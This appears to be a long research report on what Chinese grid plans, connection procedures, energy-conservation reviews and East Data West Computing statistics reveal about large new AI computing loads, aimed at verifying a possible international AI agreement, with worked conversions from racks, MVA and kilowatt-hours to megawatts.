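# What China's power planning records show, and withhold, about large new computing loads

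## Who plans China's grid and how a large user gets connected

Three state-owned companies own and run China's electricity grid, and government planning offices decide which major lines and substations those companies may build. Anyone who wants a lot of power for a new factory, railway or data center has to deal with both, and leaves records with most of the offices involved. Suppose a developer plans a computing cluster, a large group of AI chips at one site, that will draw 300 megawatts, roughly what the homes of two and a half million people in China use. Which documents would exist, and who could read them?

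These questions matter most to people who would have to check an international agreement on AI. If governments agreed to limit the largest training runs, or to declare the sites that could host them, each would want to test the others' declarations. A site's power supply is harder to hide than its chips, which are small and easy to move, because a site of this size needs a substation and a high-voltage line, and officials have to approve both. The timing also looks promising for an outsider, meaning a researcher or foreign body that can read open documents but not the internal files of Chinese officials or grid companies. In *Cover Story*, a 2026 Caixin article on AI and the grid, Zhao, Fan and Han put the time to build a large computing center at 8 to 24 months, and the time to plan, approve and build a substation at three to five years. On those figures, the grid's paperwork should appear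 well before the servers do.

### The planners and the three grid companies

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the central government's planning ministry. It drafts the five-year plans, sets the tariffs that grid companies charge, and makes some of the largest investment decisions itself. The National Energy Administration (NEA), which sits under it, draws up national power plans and supervises the companies that supply electricity. The State Electricity Regulatory Commission's *供电监管办法* (2009), supervision measures that the NDRC revised in 2024, make the NEA and its regional offices responsible for that supervision. Each province has its own development and reform commission and usually an energy bureau, and officials at this level or below decide on most individual substations.

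The grid companies propose projects, pay for them and run them afterwards. State Grid, the world's largest utility, expects to invest about 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years, according to *Grid upgrade to power tech prowess* (Zheng, 2026). China Southern Power Grid serves Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan.

State Grid does not supply western Inner Mongolia, which has its own grid company, Inner Mongolia Power Group, owned by the regional government. When the National Energy Administration (2017) told the industry to connect users faster, it addressed State Grid, Southern Grid and Inner Mongolia Power as separate companies. Inner Mongolia Power's network, the Mengxi grid, includes Ulanqab, 300 kilometers from Beijing, where Zhao and colleagues report contracts for more than 5 million standard server racks, though this figure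 does not show how many are running. The network also includes Horinger, near Hohhot, a zone that the government has designated for data centers under its East Data West Computing program. State Grid supplies the east of the region, including Chifeng, where Tencent runs a small computing trial on green power. A search of State Grid's notices alone would therefore find Chifeng but miss Ulanqab.

State Grid and Southern Grid operate through provincial companies, which have city and county supply companies under them. The voltage a user needs determines which of these it deals with. Under State Grid's internal rules for connecting users, *国家电网有限公司业扩报装管理规则* (2019), the city company receives a 220-kilovolt user's application and sends the reply, while the provincial company organizes the site survey, design review and final inspection. At least two offices in the group therefore hold records on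 a 300-megawatt site.

### Units and voltage levels

A megawatt measures how fast a site draws power at a given moment, and a kilowatt-hour measures how much it has used over a period. A constant load of 300 megawatts would use about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours in a year. Zhao and colleagues report that the computing industry of Datong, an old coal city in northern China, used more than 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. That works out to an average draw of nearly 700 megawatts, though the figure doesn't show how many sites share it. Grid engineers care most about megawatts because the wires have to carry the peak.

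A data center's servers and network equipment use only part of the power it draws, and the rest goes to cooling and losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the total power divided by the power that this equipment uses, called IT power. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) reports that China's average PUE was 1.48 at the end of an action plan the government launched in 2021, and that the target for large data centers was 1.25 by 2025. A site that draws 300 megawatts in total has 240 megawatts of IT power at a PUE of 1.25 and about 203 at 1.48. If one document gives a site's total power and another gives its IT power, the first figure will therefore be a quarter higher at a PUE of 1.25 and nearly half higher at 1.48, even though both are correct.

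Makers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), because a transformer also has to carry current that does no useful work. Multiplying MVA by the power factor, usually about 0.95, gives megawatts. At that factor, our 300 megawatts needs about 316 MVA, plus any spare capacity in case a transformer fails. The NDRC's *供电营业规则* (Power Supply Business Rules, 2024), which apply nationwide, require a power factor of at least 0.90 from nearly all high-voltage users at peak hours.

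That number determines the connection voltage. Chinese grids step power down from 500 kilovolts, the regional backbone, to 220 and then to 110, which typically feeds a city district or an industrial estate. Much of the northwest uses 750 and 330 kilovolts instead of 500 and 220. Suzhou Power Supply Company (2026), a State Grid subsidiary in a rich industrial city, lists 110-kilovolt transformers of 40 to 80 MVA. Its Hongzhuang substation has three of 63 MVA each, for a total of 189, far short of 316. A load of several hundred megawatts should therefore connect at 220 kilovolts, or 330 in the northwest.

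The highest supply voltage for ordinary users is 220 (330) kilovolts. Neither the Power Supply Business Rules nor the national standard for supply plans, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical guidelines for power supply schemes of users connected to power grid* (2023), lists a higher one. A user at 110 kilovolts or more must design its receiving equipment as a terminal substation, so a cluster of this size will normally have a dedicated substation. The 500-kilovolt level is needed when a whole district of data centers outgrows its supply. Zhao and colleagues describe how the local power authorities in Gui'an, in Guizhou province, had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's capacity.

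A developer could avoid a 220-kilovolt connection by dividing the site's load among three or four 110-kilovolt substations. Each would look like ordinary district supply, so an outsider would have to notice that the substations are side by side to recognize a single large user.

### One project, from filing to switch-on

The developer starts with an investment filing. The State Council's *企业投资项目核准和备案管理条例* (2016), the regulation on company investment, requires formal approval only for projects that bear on national security, the nationwide layout of major industry, strategic resources or major public interests. Other projects need only a filing. Data centers normally need a filing and public substations approval. Chongqing's municipal government (2025) kept this division when it revised its local rules in March 2025.

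To file, the company enters its own details on a government platform, along with the project's name, site, scale, contents and total investment, and declares that the project fits industrial policy. These requirements don't include a figure in megawatts. The filing takes effect once the information is complete, without anyone's approval. A company that files false information and then ignores an order to correct it is fined between 20,000 and 50,000 yuan, a tiny amount compared with the cost of such a site. For an outsider, the useful part may be the project code, which the platform generates for each project and every later office has to use.

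Land also has to be arranged early. A high-voltage user must show the grid company proof of its rights to the site, the project's approval papers and a list of equipment. The substation needs its own land, and its sponsor must get an opinion on the site from the natural resources authority before applying for approval, unless the work stays on land already in use.

The next step is the energy-conservation review, the official check of expected energy use. Inner Mongolia's *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025), which apply new national measures in the region, forbid a company to start building without a favorable opinion. The company must already have its filing, because it has to attach it to the application. It also submits a report that states the project's yearly energy consumption, the first figure a government office receives that converts directly into megawatts.

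The size of that number determines who conducts the review. Officials measure energy use in tonnes of standard coal, and the regional government reviews projects that use 10,000 tonnes or more a year. At the usual conversion of 0.123 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a steady load of about 9 megawatts reaches that threshold. Our 300-megawatt cluster would use about 320,000 tonnes a year on that conversion, and nearly 800,000 on the alternative one, which counts the coal that a power station burns to make the electricity. In sectors that the NDRC treats as key, it reviews projects of 500,000 tonnes or more on the higher of the two figures. Whether the NDRC in Beijing or the regional government in Hohhot reviews our cluster therefore depends on whether the NDRC counts data centers among those sectors.

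A user sends the city supply company a connection application requesting a stated capacity. For a user at 110 kilovolts or above, State Grid then requires a connection design study, which the user commissions from a qualified firm and pays for. The grid company's research institute uses the study to write a supply plan, which the company's departments review together. The plan lists the user's name, address, capacity and industry, and the connection point and voltage of each incoming line. It would be very useful to outsiders, but the company shares it only with the customer.

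Under the 2024 rules, the grid company has 20 working days to answer a user that wants two separate sources of supply, as a data center generally does. State Grid's 2019 rules allowed 30 working days, and Guangdong Power Grid, a Southern Grid subsidiary, now has a limit of 20. The plan lapses after a year if the user has not begun its construction work, though the user can ask for an extension. If the grid still lacks capacity after the company has shifted load elsewhere, the company may tell the applicant to wait.

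The substation needs separate approval, and the level of government that grants it varies. Under the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's guide for grid projects up to 220 kilovolts, *企业投资项目(电网工程项目)核准告知承诺办理服务指南* (2022), the city or its districts decide, but the project must already appear in a provincial or city energy plan. The Inner Mongolia Energy Bureau approves 500-kilovolt projects that stay inside the region, under national plans, and lower-voltage projects that cross prefecture boundaries. Its handbook for applicants, *自治区本级能源项目核准（备案）事项操作手册* (2026), commits the bureau to deciding within 15 working days and publishing the result.

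Before construction, the project owner must also get the local environment bureau to approve an environmental report form, the short type of impact assessment. Tenders for design, equipment and building work follow these steps or overlap with them. The grid company buys for its side of the ownership boundary and the user buys for the other. The boundary is typically the first pole outside the user's fence or substation. Finally, the grid company inspects the works, signs a supply contract, installs the meters and switches on the power.

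The table follows the order that current rules imply for a data center with a new substation. Some of that order is fixed, with the filing coming before the energy-conservation review, the site opinion before substation approval, and both the review and the environmental report form before construction. The steps in the middle rows often overlap, because State Grid will open an application once the user provides proof of identity and a written promise to supply the remaining documents.

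| Step | Who holds the record | Normally published? |
|---|---|---|
| Investment filing | Local investment authority, on the online platform | Usually the basic entry |
| Land and site opinion | Natural resources bureau | Land sales yes; site opinions often |
| Energy-conservation review | Provincial or regional authority; NDRC for the largest in key sectors | Sometimes the decision; the company's report no |
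| Connection application | City supply company | No |
| Connection design study and supply plan | User, its design firm, provincial grid company | No |
| Substation approval | Provincial energy bureau, or city development and reform commission | Yes, with security exceptions |
| Environmental report form | Local environment bureau | Yes, for comment |
| Tenders | Grid company; user for its own works | Grid company's mostly yes; a private user's often no |
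| Inspection, supply contract, energization | Grid company and user | No, apart from occasional news |

A project can appear in public records even when its file is unpublished. Beijing's Development and Reform Commission posted the results of its spot checks on energy-conservation reviews for the last quarter of 2025. The list names the second phase of a computing park in Fangshan and a cloud data center, along with the owner of each, but gives no energy figures.

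Secrecy rules can keep a project out of several public records at once. Projects that involve state secrets stay off the online platform and, in Inner Mongolia, need no separate energy-conservation review. Defense-industry firms file under separate rules. The region's energy bureau also withholds approval results where publication might endanger national security, public safety, economic security or social stability, which are broad grounds. A military computing cluster, or a civilian one that officials chose to classify, could go through the whole process and leave little public evidence beyond what its neighbors can see.

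The official deadlines total only 60 working days, or about twelve weeks: 19 for the energy-conservation review, 20 for the supply plan, 15 for substation approval, and six for inspection and connection. This excludes extensions and the time applicants spend on their reports. A substation takes three to five years, so nearly all of that time must go to planning, land, equipment and construction. A developer who wants to open in eighteen months cannot wait that long and will look for a site where a substation already exists or is well advanced. In that case the grid record appears years before the load, as an outsider would hope, but it does not name the user. Grid planners may not have known who the user would be either, because they see little of what private data centers intend.

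### No public list of requests

Some US grid operators publish figures on the large users waiting to connect. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, regularly reports how many megawatts these users have applied to connect and for which years. China has no public national or provincial list of this kind, even one that omits users' names.

Supply companies are required to publish mostly procedural information. The disclosure requirements in the Power Supply Business Rules cover policies, service standards, fees and complaint channels. State Grid also has its city companies publish the spare capacity of transformers and lines up to 220 kilovolts, so a developer can see where there is room but not who has asked for it. The data for generators can be very detailed. Suzhou Power Supply Company accounts for 926 transformers and, for each one it lists, gives the substation, the rated capacity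 and the room left for solar panels and other generators. A similar table of requests from users would be easy to produce.

Officials in at least one city treat such information as worth protecting. A 2024 notice from the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization and the NEA's regional office, *关于开展本市用户受电工程专项整治的通知*, lists leaking information about users' connection works among the abuses to be eliminated, along with excessive fees and steering customers to favored contractors. The notice is aimed at corruption in the market for building work, and nothing in it suggests an intent to hide data centers, but it still keeps the information from outsiders.

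In its notice on grid tariffs, the NDRC (2023) ordered grid companies to report the total capacity that users have applied for at each voltage level. The reports are due to its price department and the provincial price authorities by the end of May each year. A jump in applications at 220 kilovolts in one province would show up in these reports, which price officials can see but outsiders cannot.

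## What grid companies and provinces publish in their plans

Grid companies and the government publish a good deal about what they intend to build, but the grid companies do not publish what users have asked for. China plans its power system in five-year periods, and the current one runs from 2026 to 2030. National plans set targets and list the largest lines, provinces write their own plans, and the grid companies turn these into budgets and lists of projects. If planners saw the need in time, the lines and substations for a 300-megawatt cluster should appear somewhere in these documents, though an outsider would still have to recognize them.

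### The national plans

The government issued a plan for the whole energy system, *新型能源体系建设“十五五”规划* (2026), on June 25, 2026, according to China Policy's *blueprint for new energy system with over C¥20 tn in investment* (2026). A separate plan for the power system, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划* (2026), became public on August 3 (Liu Yang 2026, in the China Securities Journal), seven months into the period it covers.

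The power plan has 16 headline targets. Generating capacity should grow from 3,890 to 5,400 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts), and the capacity to send power from west to east should grow from 340 to more than 420 gigawatts. The plan also lists ten proposed links between regional grids, such as Shaanxi to Chongqing and Sichuan to Guizhou. It covers computing only through policy. Planners are to site computing and power projects together, give computing facilities a highly reliable supply, and concentrate pilot projects in the national computing hubs, the eight regions that the East Data West Computing program marks out for data centers. The plan gives no megawatt figure for data centers and lists no sites or users.

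The plan doesn't state the expected peak demand either, but readers can estimate it from two figures. The plan sets a target for users to be able to cut their demand by more than 5 percent of the national peak, and elsewhere puts that cut at more than 100 gigawatts, so the 2030 peak should be around 2,000 gigawatts. Industry forecasts lead to a similar figure. Huanqiu's *利好!4万亿元,投资方向确定了!*, a news report on State Grid's investment, gives the China Electricity Council's forecast of 1,570 to 1,630 gigawatts for the 2026 peak and a State Grid planner's estimate that consumption will grow about 5.5 percent a year. If the peak grows at that rate, it will reach roughly 1,980 gigawatts in 2030. A 300-megawatt cluster is 0.015 percent of that, which is too small to detect in a national total.

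The National Energy Administration expects the computing sector to use 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say*, but neither plan includes that figure. It equals an average draw of about 91 gigawatts, or that of some 300 clusters of the size considered here.

The energy plan is much more specific about other industries. It lists individual coal-mining areas in western Inner Mongolia and gas storage sites in Heilongjiang and Xinjiang. Despite its data-center contracts, Ulanqab appears only as the starting point of a hydrogen pipeline to the Beijing region. This is probably because officials have to approve mines, pipelines and long-distance lines, but not data centers.

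Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, sees a real change in how the new energy plan treats data centers. The previous plan listed them under "new infrastructure", while the new one refers to computing power and treats it as an electricity load for planners to connect to clean energy. Ma infers that Beijing wants data centers in the west to absorb surplus wind and solar power. This may well be right about policy, and it helps outsiders decide which regions to watch, but planners have not published the loads they are now supposed to plan for.

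### Provincial plans

Inner Mongolia's power plan for 2021 to 2025, which the Inner Mongolia government (2022) posted in March 2022, gives a useful baseline for 2020. The region consumed 390 billion kilowatt-hours that year and had 146 gigawatts of generating capacity, and the Mengxi grid had a 500-kilovolt backbone of three horizontal and four vertical routes. That consumption equals an average load of about 44 gigawatts. Our cluster would add less than 1 percent to it, which is smaller than an ordinary forecasting error, even though Inner Mongolia is one of the regions where data centers matter most.

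Guangdong, in Southern Grid's area, also dated its 14th Five-Year energy plan March 2022. In that plan, *广东省能源发展“十四五”规划* (2022), the section on demand forecasts begins on page 9 and the next chapter begins on page 10. A section that short has room for provincial totals but hardly for individual parks, let alone users. The later chapters cover clean energy, security of supply, technology and the energy industry.

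Inner Mongolia and Gansu, both computing hubs, have announced plans for 2026 to 2030 that are largely about sending power elsewhere. Inner Mongolia plans 12 ultra-high-voltage projects, according to China Services Info's *Inner Mongolia to build 12 UHV power projects during 2026–30* (2026). Six are direct-current lines to distant provinces, and six are alternating-current lines that join Ulanqab, Baotou and other energy centers to places of high demand. Gansu's outline includes corridors to Hunan, Shandong, Zhejiang and Sichuan, according to SMM's summary, *Gansu Outlines "15th Five-Year Plan" for Power Grid Expansion and UHV Corridors* (2026). These entries are easy to misread because a new line at Ulanqab may carry wind power out, bring power in for servers, or do both at different hours.

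Provinces and cities write separate plans for computing, which don't follow the same calendar as the power plans. The plan for Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia hub, *银川市算力产业发展规划* (2025), covers 2025 to 2027 and overlaps two five-year power plans. Some governments have noticed this mismatch. Under Inner Mongolia's 2024 measures for the computing industry, officials are to align computing plans with grid and renewable energy plans, and to build the grid "moderately ahead" of the industry's needs.

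In Guangdong, Southern Grid has announced projects for a specific data-center zone. Meng Yingru, reporting for Huanqiu, describes the company's plans for two 500-kilovolt stations and five 220-kilovolt substations in the city of Shaoguan between 2021 and 2025, partly to serve the data-center cluster that the national program assigns to the city. The announcement links the projects to the cluster as a whole and gives a target for racks, but it names no users. The two 500-kilovolt stations collect the output of wind and solar plants, so their transformer capacity does not show how much power the data centers could draw.

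### What the grid companies announce

State Grid's investment program of about 4 trillion yuan averages 800 billion a year, compared with 650 billion in 2025, according to Oman Observer's *China grid investment to hit record $574 bn* (2026). The national total, including Southern Grid and the regional companies, should exceed 5 trillion yuan, according to Global Transmission's *China's power grid investment to exceed CNY5 trillion under 15th Five-Year Plan*.

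Zheng presents the program partly as support for China's AI economy, and some of the money will certainly serve data centers. But State Grid attributes the increase to a shortage of capacity to absorb renewable power and move it between regions, as reported in Yicai Global's *China's State Grid to Invest Record USD574 Billion Over Next Five Years*. The measures it announced in August 2026 include 15 new direct-current lines between regions, according to Sxcoal's *State Grid unveils measures to boost clean energy capacity*. An outsider therefore can't treat the program's size as a measure of computing. The program is also separate from the 4 trillion yuan in Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), which is the NDRC's estimate of direct investment in computing networks over the same five years.

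Grid companies also issue annual reports and bond prospectuses for investors, who want to know about debts, earnings and the largest construction projects. A 220-kilovolt substation for one customer is unlikely to be among those projects when the budget is 800 billion yuan a year.

Provincial grid companies publish more usable numbers. State Grid's Shanghai company plans 16 projects at 500 kilovolts and above by 2030, and 30,140 MVA of new transformer and converter capacity at 220 kilovolts and above, according to Xinmin Evening News (2026). The company expects the city's peak load to reach 50 gigawatts. The 316 MVA that our cluster needs would be about 1 percent of the new capacity.

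When a large substation opens, the grid company usually announces its name, its capacity and a general reason for building it. In December 2025 State Grid added a 1,000-MVA transformer at the 500-kilovolt Chefang substation in Suzhou. Huanqiu's report on the expansion cites rapid growth in load from advanced manufacturing and data centers, without naming a company in either industry. Outsiders who search only in English may also miss that two reports describe the same project. The new 500-kilovolt substation at Gui'an in Guizhou is called Machang, or Yungu ("cloud valley"), in Guiyang Daily (2026). SMM's *First 500 kV Substation in Guiyang Gu'an New Area Enhances Power Supply* (2026) calls it "Ma'an" and misspells Gui'an as "Gu'an".

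### The data-center park in Yangzhou

Yangzhou, a city on the Yangtze in Jiangsu province, has released unusually detailed figures. Liu (2025), in *Jiangsu data centers drive grid expansion*, reports that the local State Grid company will spend 582 million yuan between 2025 and 2027 on one 500-kilovolt project and three 220-kilovolt projects. Together they will add 1,500 MVA of capacity to support data centers. In March 2025, the three largest users in the city's big data park already had 520 MVA of capacity between them, and Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom had asked for more. When the projects are finished, 220-kilovolt lines will reach the park from five directions and support seven 220-kilovolt substations and one 110-kilovolt substation.

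At a power factor of 0.95, 520 MVA is 494 megawatts. Liu doesn't give the split, but at least one of the park's three users must have about 165 megawatts or more. That is enough capacity to be a large computing load, meaning a data center or group of data centers at one place that draws 100 megawatts or more.

Liu doesn't name the three users either, but they are very probably Tencent, China Telecom and China Mobile. Huanqiu reported in late 2025 that all three had cloud centers in the park, which is in Yizheng, a small city under Yangzhou's administration, and that another company, Zhonglian Data, was building there. Each center has two 220-kilovolt supplies. In June 2026 Huanqiu again listed the three as the park's major data centers. It is unknown how much of the 520 MVA each user has.

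The June 2026 article also gives the park's consumption, so readers can compare capacity with use. The park used 1.254 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 181 percent more than the year before.

| Published figure | Converted | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 520 MVA, three largest users, March 2025 | 494 MW | Each user's share; whether spare transformers count |
| 1.254 billion kWh, whole park, 2025 | 143 MW on average | The peak; the load at each site |
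| Growth of 181 percent in 2025 | 51 MW on average in 2024 | Which users grew |
| 1,500 MVA of new capacity, 2025 to 2027 | At most 1,425 MW | Location and opening date of each project |

The average load in 2025 was 29 percent of what the three users' 520 MVA of capacity would allow, so treating that capacity as actual load would have overestimated it by a factor of more than three. Part of the gap is due to growth, since a park that nearly triples its consumption in a year must end the year with a load well above its average. Backup supplies and capacity reserved before servers arrive may explain some of the rest.

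The 1,500 MVA total may count the same power twice, because power from the backbone passes through a 500-kilovolt transformer and then a 220-kilovolt one. If the 500-kilovolt project is a single 1,000 MVA transformer, the size installed at Chefang, the backbone could deliver up to 950 megawatts more, and the remaining 500 MVA would only help distribute it. If the project consists of lines instead, all 1,500 MVA would be at 220 kilovolts. In both cases, firm capacity, the load a substation can still serve after losing its largest transformer, would be lower, but the announcement doesn't list the transformers needed to calculate it.

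The 500-kilovolt project is probably separate from State Grid's expansion of the Gaoyou substation in Yangzhou. That expansion added a 1,000-MVA transformer, according to Power Line's *SGCC and CSG complete 500 kV grid projects in Jiangsu and Guizhou* (2026). The city and voltage match, and the size is plausible, but the expansion serves the northern part of the Yangzhou and Taizhou grid, while Yizheng lies west of the city on the Yangtze.

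Planned spending is a poor guide to capacity here too. Huanqiu reports that State Grid Yangzhou now plans to spend about 2.307 billion yuan on the park's 220-kilovolt network between 2026 and 2030. At the earlier announcement's ratio of 388,000 yuan per MVA, this would buy nearly 6,000 MVA. But the new money is for a ring of lines with several supply points, and building that ring could use most of the budget without adding many transformers. The two budgets also overlap in 2026 and 2027, so the same project could be in both.

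Even so, these figures would help someone check an AI agreement. If a government declared that the data centers in the park drew 50 megawatts in total, an inspector could cite its own press to show that they had averaged nearly three times that in 2025. The same material would not show whether Tencent had declared its center correctly, or whether the load came from training AI models or from ordinary cloud services.

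The Yangzhou figures are public because a local company chose to publicize its service to an important industry. Jiangsu has a more systematic record. Officials there have combined grid, land and computing plans on a single map covering 167 industrial parks. They put the external power lines for major computing projects on a special reserve list so that these lines are built first. Huanqiu describes the list but doesn't name any project on it.

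### Five-year plans and eight-month data centers

Zhao and colleagues report that a data center can be ready in as little as eight months. But developers can expect to wait at least three to five years for a connection at 220 kilovolts or above, Wang Zesen, a researcher at State Grid Jibei, told Yicai Global in November 2026. His company supplies northern Hebei, where data centers already account for more than 10 percent of electricity use.

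A plan that comes out every five years is slow compared with these times. Inner Mongolia's plan for 2021 to 2025 appeared in March 2022, almost 15 months into the period. A developer who chose a site in the region that April, next to a substation with spare capacity, could have opened a data center before the end of the year. In the five years a plan covers, a developer could build seven such data centers one after another. Even a new substation proposed soon after a plan came out could be in service before the next plan.

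Load can grow just as fast. In Zhongwei, the other main computing city of the Ningxia hub, the cloud industry's load doubled in a year to 313.5 megawatts, according to China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026). That is about the size of our cluster. The figure covers the whole city, so we can't tell from it whether the growth came from one new site or ten.

Officials can amend a plan during its term, and both Inner Mongolia's plan and the national power plan provide for evaluation and adjustment. In places with rules like Shenzhen's, officials would have to amend the plan before approving a substation that isn't in it. For an outsider, an amendment would be more informative than the original plan. The original mostly reflects growth that planners already expected, while a 220-kilovolt substation added in the third year suggests that a large user has arrived.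 An outsider could see this only if the developer needs a new substation and the authority publishes the amended list.

Grid companies are trying to solve their side of the problem by building before users arrive. An official at the energy regulator's Jiangsu office told Huanqiu that power supply should be ready before computing facilities need it, whereas until now users had waited for power. In Gui'an, the Machang substation went into service on March 27, 2026, after only 11 months of construction, which suggests that planning and approvals take up most of the three to five years. A local grid official told People's Daily that the company had built it in advance to support the computing cluster. The district's information sector, which includes its data centers, used 1.922 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, or about 440 megawatts on average, up 71 percent from a year earlier.

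Guizhou's grid projects showed that Gui'an was preparing for hundreds of megawatts of computing, but not which users it was for. An environmental filing does identify one user in the same area, Huawei Cloud, as the owner of a 220-kilovolt substation (贵州省水利水电勘测设计研究院, *贵安华为云数据中心 AZ3 马场区域一期项目 220kV 变电站工程环境影响评价报告表*, 2025).

Plans and project announcements can therefore give early warning of a large new load's location more easily than of its user or timing. The location is easier to spot in smaller places. In Yizheng or Gui'an, a new 500-kilovolt project stands out because little else there needs so much power. In Suzhou, which uses more electricity than any other prefecture-level city in China, factories could account for all of Chefang's extra 1,000 MVA, so a developer who wanted to avoid attention would do better to build there.

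## What the East Data West Computing program discloses

East Data West Computing is China's national program for steering new data centers toward regions with plentiful land and electricity. Most demand for computing comes from eastern cities, while the north and west have more wind, sun and cool air. The government marked out ten data-center zones, called clusters, inside the program's eight hubs and set rules on what companies may build there. Because grid plans rarely identify a user, these zones are a sensible place for an outsider to start looking for our 300-megawatt computing cluster.

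### Hubs, clusters and rules

Guizhou's leaders had the idea for the program first, proposing the Gui'an New Area in 2011 and using the province's cool climate and hydropower to attract cloud companies, according to China Brief's *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan* (2025). On May 24, 2021, the NDRC and three other central agencies adopted a national version in an implementation plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021). Under the plan, officials are to coordinate their policies on data centers, networks, land, energy and water, and to prevent a rush of construction that exceeds demand. Liu Jiamin (2021), an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho, counts nine tasks in the plan, including closer monitoring of data centers' energy use.

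The government launched construction in the hubs and clusters below on February 17, 2022, as Hanso (2025) recounts in *More Than Meets the AI*.

| Hub | Clusters | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Fast response |
| Yangtze River Delta | Delta demonstration zone (parts of Shanghai, Suzhou and Jiaxing); Wuhu | Fast response |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Fast response |
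| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu (Chengdu); Chongqing | Fast response |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Work that can wait |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger, including the Jining park in Ulanqab | Work that can wait |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Work that can wait |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Work that can wait |

Offline analysis and backup are among the tasks that can tolerate a short network delay. China Brief notes that remote data centers are also suitable for training AI models. The last four hubs therefore deserve particular attention.

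Late in 2021 the NDRC and three other agencies decided that new large data centers should in principle go inside the clusters. Local governments were not to offer land or tax favors to new ones outside the hubs. *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (Yang Jie and He Yupu, 2022), a China Securities Journal report, describes these rules and adds that the NDRC has drawn a physical boundary for each cluster. The Inner Mongolia government's 2024 measures define a large data center as one with at least 3,000 standard racks. National statistics count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts of IT power, so the threshold is 7.5 megawatts. Our computing cluster, with 240 megawatts of IT power at a PUE of 1.25, would count as 96,000 standard racks. A company that builds in the region but outside a cluster loses official support, though a rich company might accept that.

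The NDRC also wants an average PUE below 1.25 in the eastern clusters and below 1.2 in the western ones. It wants average occupancy, the share of racks in use, to be at least 65 percent. The Chinese government's 2024 action plan for green data centers discourages new large projects in cities where less than half the existing racks are in use. The plan also set a goal for the hubs to receive at least 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

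New data centers in the hubs must get more than 80 percent of their power from green sources, and in March 2025 central agencies called for an even higher share, Huanqiu reported. Operators most often comply by buying green certificates, according to *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the consultancy Rystad Energy. A data center can buy certificates without a line to a wind farm, so compliance often leaves no physical evidence for an outsider to find.

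### Converting racks to power

Officials report the program's progress in racks, occupancy, power usage effectiveness (PUE), computing speed and investment. Rack counts are the easiest of these to convert into power draw. Multiplying the number of standard racks by 2.5 kilowatts gives the IT power they could draw. Multiplying that by occupancy, to allow for empty racks, and by PUE gives the total draw.

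The best public figures by area come from *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告* (Li, Wang and colleagues, Tsinghua University, 2024), which compares 21 areas within the clusters using official statistics and interviews with officials and data-center operators. The table shows the converted figures for the five areas with the highest overall scores.

| Area, end of 2023 | Standard racks | Occupancy | PUE | Estimated total draw |
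|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger New Area | 177,000 | 60.9% | 1.21 | 326 MW |
| Gui'an information park | 153,000 | 58% | 1.30 | 288 MW |
| Zhongwei cloud base | 87,000 | 89.6% | 1.25 | 244 MW |
| Zhangbei county, Zhangjiakou | 79,000 | 85% | 1.20 | 201 MW |
| Jining park, Ulanqab | 38,000 | 67.5% | 1.21 | 78 MW |

These estimates are probably too high, because a server in an occupied rack seldom runs at its rated power. Zhongwei's rack count implies a load of 244 megawatts. The load of its cloud industry doubled in a year to 313.5 megawatts, so it was about 157 megawatts at the start of that year, which was most likely a year or more after the rack count. In Gui'an, the growth in electricity use implies an average load of about 260 megawatts in the first half of 2025, still below the estimate for the end of 2023.

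Nationally, too, racks drew much less power than they were rated for. *中国绿色算力发展研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Horinger New Area, 2024) reports that China's 8.1 million standard racks used 150 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, an average of 2.1 kilowatts per rack, including cooling. A full rack running at its rated power would draw 3.7 kilowatts at that year's average PUE of 1.48. An outsider who assumed full racks would therefore have overestimated national consumption by about three quarters.

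Sources also differ in what they mean by a rack. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) lists several proposed data centers that each have 3,000 "standard racks" and a design power of 18 megawatts, or 6 kilowatts per rack. Li and colleagues describe an Alibaba data center in Zhangbei with 3,000 physical racks and 37 megawatts of IT power, or more than 12 kilowatts per rack. The same number of racks can therefore mean 7.5, 18 or 37 megawatts. The Alibaba entry also gives an electrical capacity of 51 MVA, or about 48 megawatts, which is consistent with 37 megawatts of IT load plus cooling. Few sites have published figures that outsiders can cross-check in this way.

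Some descriptions of working sites also count planned racks. Li and colleagues write in one passage that China Mobile's data center in Hohhot has 204,000 standard racks, and in another that the eight buildings finished so far hold 21,400. The smaller figure may count physical racks instead of standard ones, which could explain part of the tenfold gap, but 10 of the 18 planned buildings were also unfinished.

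Direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, according to Hanso, but the cost per rack varies too much to convert this figure reliably into megawatts. China Mobile's budget in Hohhot works out to about 74,000 yuan per planned rack, and China Unicom's in Zhongwei to 200,000.

### What became of Qingyang's racks

Qingyang, a city in eastern Gansu, set one of the program's clearest targets. Yang and He report that its digital economy plan of March 2022 called for 150,000 new racks of 2.5 kilowatts by the end of 2023 and 300,000 by the end of 2025. These targets equal 375 and 750 megawatts of IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, the 2023 racks would have drawn 450 megawatts if full and about 293 megawatts at the required occupancy of 65 percent.

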